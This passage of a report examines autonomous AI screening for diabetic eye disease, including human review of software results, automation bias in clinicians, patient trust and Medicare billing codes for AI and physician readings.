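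| Person reads positives; both must flag | 1,709 | 698 | 42 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Person reads everything; person's answer stands | 10,000 | 800 | 450 | 64.0% | 97.7% |
| Person reads everything; a third reader settles disagreements | 11,480 | 919 | 102 | 90.0% | 99.1% |

Reviewing every negative result finds about 102 of the 128 missed cases. It also gives about 408 healthy people a false alarm, or four for every case found. A programme whose priority is to avoid missing disease might accept this if it has enough specialist appointments for the extra referrals.

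Letting the reviewer overrule positive results removes about 795 of the 837 false alarms, but it also cancels the correct referrals of about 174 people who have the disease. These patients are harmed because they no longer have an appointment. The programme's results still look better than before, because 94% of the remaining referrals are justified and specialists see few healthy people.

In the fourth arrangement, a qualified person reads every photograph and their answer always stands, so the software has no effect on the result. The programme is exactly as accurate as the reviewer, and it finds 72 fewer cases than the software would have found alone. Routine human reading improves sensitivity only if the reviewer is more sensitive than the software or if the software's positive results can still affect the outcome when the reviewer disagrees.

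A programme can keep that weight by sending disagreements to a third reader, as England's does when its first two human graders disagree. In the example, the software and the reviewer disagree about 1,480 patients. If a third reader as accurate as the reviewer decides those cases, the programme finds more disease and raises far fewer false alarms than the software alone. This row of the table shows the best results, but it also relies most on errors being independent. The third reader sees only cases on which the software and the reviewer disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than average.

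A different reviewer would change the figures. Reviewers with the Stanford specialists' 69.5% sensitivity would wrongly overrule about 266 true cases instead of 174, while reviewers with the London graders' 94.6% sensitivity would wrongly overrule about 47. Before a clinic lets someone cancel the software's referrals, it should know how often that person misses disease.

A programme can also find more cases without a second reader by lowering the software's threshold. The German study in the UK review tested this with the RetCAD system. Moving from the manufacturer's threshold to the lowest one tested raised sensitivity from 70.4% to 93.6% and cut specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%. At the lower threshold, RetCAD found 62 more people with the disease and flagged 335 more without it, or about five extra false alarms per extra case found. That is slightly worse than the four in the example, but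 lowering the threshold takes no reviewer's time.

### When only some patients ask

Patient-requested review reaches far fewer people than a routine overread. Suppose a random 5% of the patients with a negative result ask for a human review. That is about 415 people, six or seven of whom have disease that the software missed. The reviewer finds about five of these cases and gives about 20 healthy people a false alarm, while the other 123 missed cases remain undetected.

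The result is better if the patients who ask for a review are at higher risk than those who don't. If they are three times as likely as the average patient with a negative result to have the disease, about 19 of the 415 have it and the reviewer finds about 15. That is three times as many cases for the same amount of work, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Patients who ask for a review could be at higher or lower risk than average. Someone who has had diabetes for 20 years or has noticed a change in their sight may be more inclined to question an all-clear. But people who find it easy to phone a clinic and argue may be healthier than those who never come back. If the patients who ask have half the average risk, the reviewer would find only two or three cases. A clinic could improve the chance of finding cases by offering a review to patients with a long history of diabetes or a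 software score just below the threshold, instead of waiting for them to ask.

In England's programme, second graders already re-read a random 10% of the photographs that the first grader found free of disease. In the example, re-reading a random 10% of the software's negatives would find only about 10 of the 128 missed cases. Such a sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the software misses disease, which helps the programme decide whether to keep relying on it. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers suggest that English programmes trying out software as a first reader could re-read a larger share of the negatives, at least temporarily.

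### When both readers miss the same cases

The calculations so far assume that the software and the reviewer make errors independently, which is doubtful because both look at the same photographs, with the same gaps and blur.

Lim and colleagues looked at the seven affected eyes that EyeArt had classified as negative. In each, only one of the reading centre's four wider photographs showed any retinopathy. In one of the two eyes they illustrate, the largest haemorrhage was outside the area EyeArt had analysed, so a human reviewer would have missed it too. In the other, a small haemorrhage was visible in EyeArt's own photograph, so a careful reviewer could have caught it.

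At Stanford, the only confirmed case that the software missed also had a haemorrhage outside the area photographed, and every specialist who reviewed the photographs called them negative. Newer equipment could make this problem worse. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the handheld version of the IDx-DR system takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, and that photograph has less contrast and covers less of the retina. This may make screening cheaper and easier to offer, but it gives a second reader less to check.

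To see how much shared errors matter, suppose the reviewer still finds 80% of all cases but only 40% of those that the software missed. If the reviewer checks every negative result, they then find about 51 missed cases instead of 102. If a random 5% of patients ask for a review, the reviewer finds two or three. If the 5% who ask have three times the average risk, the reviewer finds about eight.

The same overlap makes it less harmful to let the reviewer overrule positives. To reach 80% overall, this reviewer must recognise about 86% of the cases that the software found, and so dismisses about 123 of them instead of 174. In general, let *d* be the share of diseased patients whom both readers find beyond what independence predicts. Then

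sensitivity if either flags = *s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₁ × *s*₂ − *d*

sensitivity if both must flag = *s*₁ × *s*₂ + *d*.

In this case *d* is about 0.05 and can be at most about 0.10. At that maximum, the reviewer would find nothing that the software missed, so reviewing negatives would produce only false alarms.

Dow and colleagues examined whether people also struggle with the cases that the software gets wrong. Each patient had up to six human assessments, including the in-person examination. They calculated a Fleiss statistic, which is 1 if all assessors agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.71 where the software agreed with the examination and 0.06 where it did not. The researchers conclude that the disputed cases were difficult for people as well.

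That conclusion may be too strong. In almost all the disputed cases, the software's result was positive and the examination's was negative. If most human assessors also called these cases negative, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and a few dissenting answers could pull the statistic down to nearly zero. One specialist who reread the flagged photographs agreed with the examination on at least 21 of the 23 false alarms. So the specialists may have agreed with one another quite well on these cases.

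The severity of the missed cases also matters. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre's photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the software flagged 37 of them. When the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on the scans, it flagged 47 of 51. Most of the 128 missed cases in the example would therefore probably be milder, and many would still be treatable if next year's test caught them. This makes a missed case less dangerous on average, but not for the few patients with serious disease.

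### Overreads in practice

The Stanford researchers used their data to simulate a programme in which an experienced retina specialist rereads every positive result before any referral. Among the examined patients, the second reading raised the software's positive predictive value from 47.7% to 95.5% and its specificity from 60.3% to 98.2%. Sensitivity stayed at 95.5% because the specialist dismissed none of the 21 true cases the software had flagged.

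Based on the example above, overruling should lose some true cases, so this result is surprisingly good, and a different reader might not have matched it. Dow and colleagues also describe five patients who were positive according to both the software and the examination but negative according to the consensus of specialists. A programme that followed the consensus would have cancelled five correct referrals out of 21. But they also report that using the consensus instead of the single specialist changed only two diagnoses out of 80, which is hard to reconcile with those five patients.

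The simulation also included few true cases and did not use a random sample of patients, and the UK reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias in all four areas they assessed. Some of the false alarms may have been real findings. In at least two patients, close inspection of the photographs showed a haemorrhage that the examination notes did not mention. The overread is good evidence that a specialist can remove many unnecessary referrals, but weak evidence that they can do so without dismissing any true cases.

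In Scotland's screening programme, software called iGradingM reads the photographs first, and up to three levels of human graders then examine those it does not clear. The UK review describes how well this pathway detected any retinopathy or unreadable images in a quality-assurance set of 743 photographs. The set contained many more diseased and difficult eyes than ordinary screening would.

| | Software alone | After human grading |
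|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 542 of 583 | 541 of 583 |
| False alarms | 61 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
| Sensitivity | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Specificity | 61.9% | 90.0% |

Human grading removed 45 of the 61 false alarms and lost one true case. Graders who read these images on their own had an average sensitivity of 95.8% and specificity of 75.3%. If their errors were independent of the software's, they should have left about 15 false alarms, close to the 16 that remained, but lost about 23 true cases instead of one. One would expect this difference if the software had already missed most of the cases that graders tend to miss. The graders never saw the 41 affected images that the software cleared, so they could not correct those errors.

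In a programme in Navarre, Spain, four family doctors with special training read the photographs after seeing the software's proposal, then decided whether an ophthalmologist should look too. They nearly always agreed with the software when it proposed no referral. When it proposed one, agreement ranged from 0.23 for one doctor to 0.87 for another, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Two patients with similar photographs and the same software result could therefore get different outcomes depending on which doctor was on duty.

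After Navarre introduced the software, the doctors sent 13.3% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist for grading, but the share of all screened patients who had an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The UK reviewers interpret this as more selective referral. They may be right, but the study compared different years and had no control group. It also doesn't show how many of the patients the doctors didn't send had disease. Seeing the software's result first may also have influenced the doctors' decisions.

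A programme can measure how many cases the software misses only if it also checks the negative results. The US primary care service in *diabetic retinopathy telemedicine outcomes with artificial intelligence based image analysis* had people review every image from 1,052 consecutive adults over 18 months, whatever IDx-DR had reported. This avoids the main weakness of the Stanford comparison, in which few patients with a negative result had a further check. Reviewing the images still cannot reveal disease outside the area photographed.

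The UK review found no study of whether patients get a more accurate final result when software replaces the first human grader and people do the rest, which is the question most relevant to England's programme. Software was more sensitive than human readers in 10 of the review's 25 comparisons, similar in 6 and less sensitive in 9. Its specificity was lower in 12 of the 17 comparisons that measured it. These studies tested each reader alone. A system that flags twice as many healthy people might do no harm if the next grader corrects every mistake, but it might do a great deal of harm if that grader becomes tired or careless. The reviewers recommend testing the most sensitive systems within the programme to find out.

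### Photographs the software cannot grade

The example assumes that all 10,000 patients had gradable photographs, which is optimistic. At Stanford, where staff did not use drops, the software gave no result in 446 of 1,222 screenings, or 36.5%. All of those patients would need a specialist's examination if nobody else read their photographs.

A retina specialist judged 88.1% of these rejected sets of photographs good enough to interpret, and 77.7% passed a stricter test that required a consensus of specialists. Adding a human reader raised the share of all screenings with a result from 63.5% to 95.6% by the single specialist's judgment, or to 91.6% by the consensus. The specialist read nearly all of the rejected photographs during the programme, whereas the overread of positive results was simulated.

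This use of a second reader carries less risk than overruling a positive result, because the software has not found disease that the reviewer could dismiss. However, a specialist may read a dark photograph and still miss something in it, so a negative reading of a poor photograph deserves less confidence than a negative reading of a clear one. The Stanford figures show how many photographs the specialist could read, but they don't measure how often those readings were correct.

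Retina specialists at Stanford also examined 36 eyes whose photographs neither the software nor the human reader could grade. They could assess all but one, which had a dense cataract. Three of the other 35 had more-than-mild retinopathy.

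## How far patients and reviewers rely on the software

A human check is useful only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, makes reviewers less likely to disagree. Patients can also rely on the software too much, for example by treating a negative result as proof that their eyes are healthy. Other patients may dismiss a correct result because it came from a machine.

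### Why a reviewer should not see the answer first

Suppose the software clears a photograph that shows a small haemorrhage near the edge. A grader who has already read "not detected" may stop searching sooner than one who hasn't seen the result, or may notice the haemorrhage and decide it is a smudge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own. In an experiment the report cites, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

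A simple model shows the effect on a screening programme. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the reviewer just copies the software. A reviewer who would find a share *s*₂ of the missed cases when reading independently then finds only

*s*₂ × (1 − *r*).

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a reviewer who checks every negative result but copies the software's answer 30% of the time finds about 72 of the cases the software missed, instead of 102. False alarms among the negatives also fall, from about 408 to 286, so the programme's managers might think the reviewer had improved.

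### Experiments with wrong answers

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

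Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested real software that marks possible aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained a false mark. The table shows both sets of results by experience, with the mammography figures from a later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*

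| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Healthy arteries rated certainly clear: no software | Healthy arteries rated certainly clear: false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures probably overstate the harm. The radiologists always had a suggestion from the software, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. The aneurysm study did include unaided reading, and false marks had no overall effect on the most experienced group, though that group had only three people.

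Experience may give less protection when the software misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) tested 10 readers from England's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without AI (about 10 of the 14 found) and 39% with it (5 or 6 found).

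However, the readers did not simply copy the software. The set also contained 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked. If the readers had copied it often enough to explain the fall in sensitivity (*r* of about 0.45), their specificity on these cases would have fallen from 21% to about 12%. Instead, it rose to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it without AI, but only two did with AI. The software gave those marks scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

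The readers may instead have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of the reading order. The eye-tracking results give some support to automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on points in the image slightly less often with AI, at 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the software missed far more cancers in this test set than it would in ordinary screening.

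Estimates of how often automation bias occurs depend on what researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a rate of about 7% for errors that people would have avoided without the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them worse. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted every answer that matched the wrong suggestion, which includes mistakes the residents would have made without any advice.

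Some reviewers of the evidence think artificial experiments exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker effects or none. The explanation is plausible, because professionals have more reason to check. But the breast screening readers were also experts doing their usual work, and they missed many more cancers.

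*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* (2025) provides the closest evidence for eye screening. Forty-five ophthalmologists classified 120 retinal photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma, first alone and then with AI answers, 30% of which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy was 48.4% alone and 59.6% with AI. With AI, it was 63.9% when the AI's answer was correct and 47.9% when it was wrong. The last figure is close to the unaided average, but that average also covers photographs for which the AI later gave a correct answer, so the comparison is only tentative evidence that wrong answers did little harm overall.

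### Hiding the answer until the reviewer has committed

The surest way to keep a reviewer independent is to hide the software's answer until they have recorded their own. But this does not work if the reviewer receives only photographs that the software flagged, or if nearly all requests for review come from patients with a negative result, because the reviewer can then guess the software's answer.

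A programme can solve this by mixing positive and negative results. In the 10,000-patient example, a reviewer who checks the 1,709 positives could also receive 1,709 randomly chosen negatives, shuffled in with the positives. This doubles the number of readings, but the reviewer would also find about 21 of the cases the software missed.

Blind reading also takes longer. In the aneurysm study, readers averaged 179 seconds per scan without the software's marks and 136 seconds with them. If the same 43-second difference applied to retinal photographs, blind reading would add about 20 hours for the 1,709 positives, or about 100 hours for all 8,291 negatives. The real figures are probably lower, because a brain scan has far more images than a retinal screening.

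Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland for *From resistance to reliance*. All 18 said that saving time affected whether they would use AI, and most wanted its output immediately or already on the screen as they read. Seven worried that they or their colleagues might come to rely on AI too much, particularly when checking negative screening exams or working under time pressure.

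Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still be misled by it afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's heat map and yes-or-no decision and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The study compares answers before and after the advice, so it does not show whether participants would have done worse had they seen the advice from the start.

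If these effects are typical, letting people change their answer improves overall accuracy whenever the AI is right in more than about 26% of cases, since 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) ≈ 0.26. Screening software easily exceeds that. But a reviewer's job is to catch the software's errors, and in those cases changing an answer lowers accuracy. A programme can keep the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the software to a third reader, so that reviewers don't change correct answers to match the software.

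Reviewers are sometimes justified in changing their assessments after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had done so. Some had changed a mammogram's category because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A programme could therefore require any reviewer who changes an answer to name the finding that led to the change.

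### Showing findings without a verdict

Another remedy is for the software to mark suspicious spots without saying whether the patient has the disease. This should encourage the reviewer to look at the image and can make reading more efficient. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

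But a reviewer may take the absence of marks to mean that nothing is wrong. The software in the English breast screening study marked areas of the image, and readers still missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked. Marks also take time to check. The median reading time in that study was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which six ophthalmologists graded photographs for diabetic eye screening in three ways: without AI, with the software's verdict and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 marked regions. The AI made grading faster and more accurate. No task showed the marked regions without the verdict, so the study did not test whether hiding the verdict would help.

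A partial version is to show the software's answer only when it is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found it reduced the harm overall but led them to miss more cases. The clinicians may have taken a missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the breast screening readers seem to have done. A clinic that withholds uncertain answers should at least show "software unsure" in their place.

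### Testing reviewers with known errors

A programme can also add photographs of known disease to a reviewer's work, each with a false "not detected" result, and see how many the reviewer catches. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Reviewers have a reason to keep looking because they know that some results are deliberately wrong but not which ones.

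A reviewer takes as long to read a seeded photograph as a real one, so 100 of them would take 50 minutes at half a minute each. Someone would also have to choose them and keep them out of patients' records. Using only a few gives a rough estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, compared with about 71% to 87% if they catch 80 out of 100.

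No published trial appears to have tested seeding in autonomous eye screening, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. It may work best during training, because early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Dratsch and colleagues built trust by starting with correct suggestions. A clinic could instead start new reviewers on a set of cases in which the software makes several obvious mistakes.

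Seeding tests the reviewer, but the software can also get worse. In an editorial on the breast screening study, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on images representative of its own patients. She warned that even experienced readers might not notice a change after an update to the software or the X-ray machine.

Dratsch has also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. But accountability can make reviewers afraid to overrule the software, so they dismiss fewer of its false alarms. In the aneurysm study, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they did not believe, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be real.

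### What a negative eye test leaves out

False reassurance is a patient's belief that a negative result rules out more than it does. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take an autonomous eye test for diabetic retinopathy, and 20 of them have glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and often causes no symptoms until late. Even if the software makes no mistakes about retinopathy, it could give most of those 20 a negative result because it does not look for glaucoma. That accurate result can harm them if it leads them to skip the regular eye examination that could find the glaucoma.

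Human review of the photographs would not reliably solve this. The photographs usually show the optic nerve, so a careful reader might notice damage. But the ophthalmologists in the glaucoma study classified fewer than half of such photographs correctly on their own. Some of their mistakes may have been only about severity. A photograph also cannot measure the pressure inside the eye. A full examination can include that measurement, a test of side vision, and a close look at the lens and the optic nerve.

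Nobody appears to have published figures on how many patients skip later eye examinations after a negative result from an autonomous test. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients for several years and compare them with similar people who had a human-read test or none. The comparison could be biased, because people who get screened may already be more likely to attend other appointments.

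The FDA's public listing for diabetic retinopathy detection devices showed one adverse-event report as of May 2026. The report, from 2025, has two codes for the patient's problem, glaucoma and increased eye pressure. The listing does not describe what happened or name the device. The codes would fit glaucoma that went unnoticed after a negative result, glaucoma unrelated to the test, or a reaction to the drops used to widen the pupil, which can occasionally cause a sharp rise in eye pressure.

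Having only one report is also weak evidence that the tests are safe. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain serious events to the FDA, but doctors' offices, where much of this screening takes place, generally do not have to. A patient who learns years later that they have glaucoma may not connect it with an old screening result.

### Rejecting a correct result

Algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject information because it came from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, lists it among the biases that affect clinicians who work with AI. Algorithmic aversion can also affect patients.

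In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when they expected a doctor to make the diagnosis, compared with about 26% when they expected a computer to make it, although both had the same record of accuracy. Further experiments suggested that people resisted because they thought a machine would overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared in a scenario where an algorithm analysed scans for skin cancer and a doctor made the final decision.

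More recent surveys also find that patients prefer a doctor to be involved. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 cancer patients. In the nine studies that asked, most patients preferred a doctor using AI to a doctor or AI alone. In one of these, on melanoma, 166 of 199 patients (83.4%) chose AI-assisted screening. Some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that they generally preferred explainable AI and physician-led decisions. The hospitals did not choose respondents at random, so the survey cannot show how common these views are in any country.

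Patients who have tried automated eye screening seem more comfortable with it. Tran and colleagues' review includes a small pilot by Keel and colleagues at two Australian diabetes clinics, in which only 12 of 55 patients (22%) preferred manual screening. The automated test took an average of seven minutes, so its speed may have mattered more than who read the photographs. The patients had also agreed to join a study of AI, and people who distrust AI might have refused.

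None of these studies measured whether people ignore a correct result. The Rwandan trial described earlier comes closer to doing so. If its participants were averse to AI, the benefits of an immediate result outweighed that aversion.

Some doubt about a positive result is reasonable, since about half of the positive results in the 10,000-patient example are wrong. A patient who doubts theirs should still see the specialist, because the examination will show whether the result is correct.

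### What the UK patient group wanted

The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review included a group of eight members of the public, who met online four times in late 2025 to advise the reviewers on using software as a first reader in diabetic eye screening. Five had diabetes, two had a close relative with it, and one had no connection to it. The group was too small to represent the public, but its members heard far more about the evidence than survey respondents usually do.

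The group was concerned about both kinds of mistaken reliance. One member warned that people might expect AI to be "100% risk free", just as they expect a plane from London to land safely in Glasgow. The group therefore wanted programmes to explain that the software can miss disease or raise false alarms. They also thought the public would want reassurance that AI was not being used mainly to save money and would not lower their standard of care.

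They welcomed the proposal that people recheck 10% of the negative results. One member said these results needed proper auditing, because damaged trust would be "a huge problem". They disagreed about where the software should fit in the grading process. Some would let the most sensitive systems replace the first human grader, partly to save money. Others thought it safer to add the software before the existing graders until there was more evidence. Overall, they wanted more data before endorsing either approach.

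The extra false alarms from the most sensitive systems could also change how the second grader behaves, and the reviewers want this effect measured. A grader who dismisses many false alarms could start to dismiss real disease as well, the reverse of automation bias.

### What offering a review does to trust

Offering a human review could make patients more realistic about the software, or it could make them doubt their result. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an autonomous screening result. Indirect evidence suggests that human involvement usually increases trust. Hilbers and colleagues found that patients' trust often depended on a doctor's endorsement, and that patients responded better to an AI diagnosis when a doctor had confirmed it.

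Patients may trust a result more than they should because a human review is available, even though nobody has reviewed their photographs. Random rechecks can have the same effect. If people recheck 10% of negative results, the other 90% of patients with a negative result have had no second reading. A notice that says only "our specialists check results for quality" could therefore give those patients false reassurance.

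Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives patients with the same result one of three randomly chosen messages: no mention of review, an offer of review, or a statement that a person had already checked the photographs. They could ask what the patients thought the result ruled out, and record who requested a review, who saw a specialist after a positive result and who attended their next full eye examination. Until someone runs such a trial, a clinic can reduce the risk of alarming patients by offering everyone a review before the test, when they can't mistake the offer for a comment on their own result.

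## What review costs and what insurance pays

Medicare, the US federal insurance for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays more when software reads a photograph of a diabetic patient's eye than when a physician does. It generally pays for only one reading, so if a patient wants a physician to check the software's result, the clinic may have no way to bill for it.

### Three codes and their rates

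US clinics bill a different CPT code for each kind of reader. Each code covers taking the photographs and reporting on them, and the fee is the same for one eye or two. The 2026 national rates below come from Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026). Medicare patients normally pay 20% of the rate after meeting a yearly deductible, which is $283 in 2026.

| Code | Who reads the photographs | Medicare rate | Patient's 20% |
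|---|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Remote clinical staff | $18.70 | $3.74 |
| 92228 | A remote physician or other qualified professional | $30.39 | $6.08 |
| 92229 | Software, at the clinic | $46.76 | $9.35 |

A patient who has not met the deductible may owe the full rate, while one with supplementary insurance may owe nothing. Frieden's *Physician Groups Give Mixed Reviews on Medicare Fee Schedule Final Rule* reports that, from 2027, new Medicare rules will let eligible accountable care organizations, groups of providers that share responsibility for patients' costs, reduce or remove the patient's share.

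The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, builds each fee from the same formula:

payment = (physician work + practice expense + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor.

The three terms in brackets are relative value units, and the conversion factor turns them into dollars. The 2026 factor is $33.4009 for most physicians, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). Corcoran's three rates correspond to 0.56, 0.91 and 1.40 units, so they fit this factor. Medicare adjusts fees for local costs, so a clinic should look up its own rate in the CMS fee schedule.

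The rates will probably fall slightly in 2027. On 4 November 2026, CMS finalised an average cut of 2.31% for most physicians, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). If the units stay the same, the software rate will drop to about $45.68 and the physician rate to about $29.69. The units could change, since CMS also proposed a new way to calculate practice expense.

### Why software earns more than a physician

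CMS assigns no physician work to the software's billing code, so nearly all of the $46.76 is practice expense, which normally covers staff time, supplies, equipment and overhead. The main expense of an autonomous test is the software, and the formula had no obvious category for it.

Bruce Document Blog's *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026) describes in detail what CMS did. An AI system wrote the account and the blogger marked it "not verified", so the details need to be checked against the rules. In this account, the AMA committee that advises CMS on fees recommended counting a $25 "per click" charge for the software's analysis as a direct cost of the test. CMS refused because it considered the charge more like a general business expense. Commenters replied that without the analysis there was no test to pay for.

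For 2021, CMS let the regional companies that process Medicare claims set the price. For 2022, it set a national rate using the value of code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens. The two services have little in common clinically, but CMS judged their total costs to be similar. It rejected two other codes that would have produced a higher price. CMS released the final rule on 2 November 2021 (CMS, 2021), and Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, confirms that the rule set a national rate for the screening code.

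According to the blog, the committee allowed about $8 for a technician's time and about 50 cents for the camera, or about $8.50 in direct costs. The $25 charge brings the total to about $33.50 before rent and other overheads. Medicare therefore pays $16.37 more for software than for a physician because of how CMS chose to account for a company's charge, not to reward greater accuracy.

In July 2026, CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for hospital outpatient departments, which it pays under a separate system from doctors' offices. The category would include 36 codes, among them automated retinal analysis, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). For 21 of the codes, CMS proposed temporary payment groups that would keep rates close to their 2026 level while it worked on a long-term policy.

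### Billing edits and yearly limits

Medicare does not normally pay for certain pairs of billing codes together, and it checks claims against a list of these pairs, called National Correct Coding Initiative edits. According to Corcoran, any two of the three retinal codes form such a pair. A clinic that bills $46.76 for the software's result therefore generally cannot also bill $30.39 for a physician's reading of the same patient's photographs on the same day. Waiting a week would probably not help, because the physician code also covers taking the photographs, which the clinic did only once.

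In Corcoran's partial list of billing edits, both codes for human reading conflict with most ordinary office visits on the same day, but the software code does not. A family doctor who photographs a patient's eyes during a diabetes appointment can therefore bill for both the visit and the software test. If a remote physician reads the photographs instead, the practice may be able to bill only for the visit. Medicare allows exceptions to some edits when the services are separate, and the clinic marks these exceptions with a two-character modifier.

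Clinics have found these rules confusing. The AMA published guidance on the codes in June 2021 and did so again in May 2026 because of "ongoing questions". CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) covers the distinctions between the three codes and ordinary retinal photography, the use of modifiers, and when a clinic can also report an office visit. Only subscribers can read the full guidance, so a patient who disputes a bill may have to ask the clinic's billing staff for the relevant passage.

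Medicare's regional contractors add their own limits. Noridian Healthcare Solutions' policy *Remote Imaging of the Retina to Screen for Retinal Diseases* (2021) applies in ten western states. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, Noridian pays for a reading by remote staff at most once a year. A clinic should not bill for that reading or for the software test if an ophthalmologist has already examined the patient in person.

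Noridian describes the physician code mainly as a way to monitor patients who already have retinopathy, and it requires an ophthalmologist to read the photographs. The code is therefore a poor fit for someone who has just received a negative result and wants a second opinion. Even without the same-day edit, a clinic in those states could have trouble justifying a claim for that review.

### When a patient asks for a physician's reading

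Suppose a Medicare patient who has met her deductible gets a negative result from the software and asks for a physician to look at her photographs. The test has already cost her $9.35. How much more she pays for the physician's review depends on who covers its cost.

The clinic can absorb the cost of the review, in which case the patient pays nothing more. If an outside reader charges the clinic the Medicare rate of $30.39, the clinic has $16.37 left from its $46.76 payment. If it also owes the software company $25, it loses $8.63 on the test before paying the camera operator. Actual charges vary by contract, but a clinic cannot do this for every patient at the current rate.

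The patient can also pay for the reading herself, if the clinic is allowed to charge her. When Medicare rejects a claim because of a coding edit, the clinic cannot bill the patient, even if she agreed in writing to pay. It can usually bill her for a service that Medicare considers unnecessary if it warns her in advance and states the likely price. A clinic that wants to offer paid reviews should ask its Medicare contractor which rule applies.

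The remaining option is a new examination on another day, which the eye doctor bills separately. Medicare covers an eye examination for diabetic retinopathy once a year, and patients with symptoms can have an examination for those symptoms. If Medicare's approved amount were $150, for example, her share would be $30.

| What happens | Patient's share of the first test | Patient's cost for the check | Total |
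|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic absorbs the reading | $9.35 | $0 | $9.35 |
| Patient pays for the reading at the Medicare rate | $9.35 | $30.39 | $39.74 |
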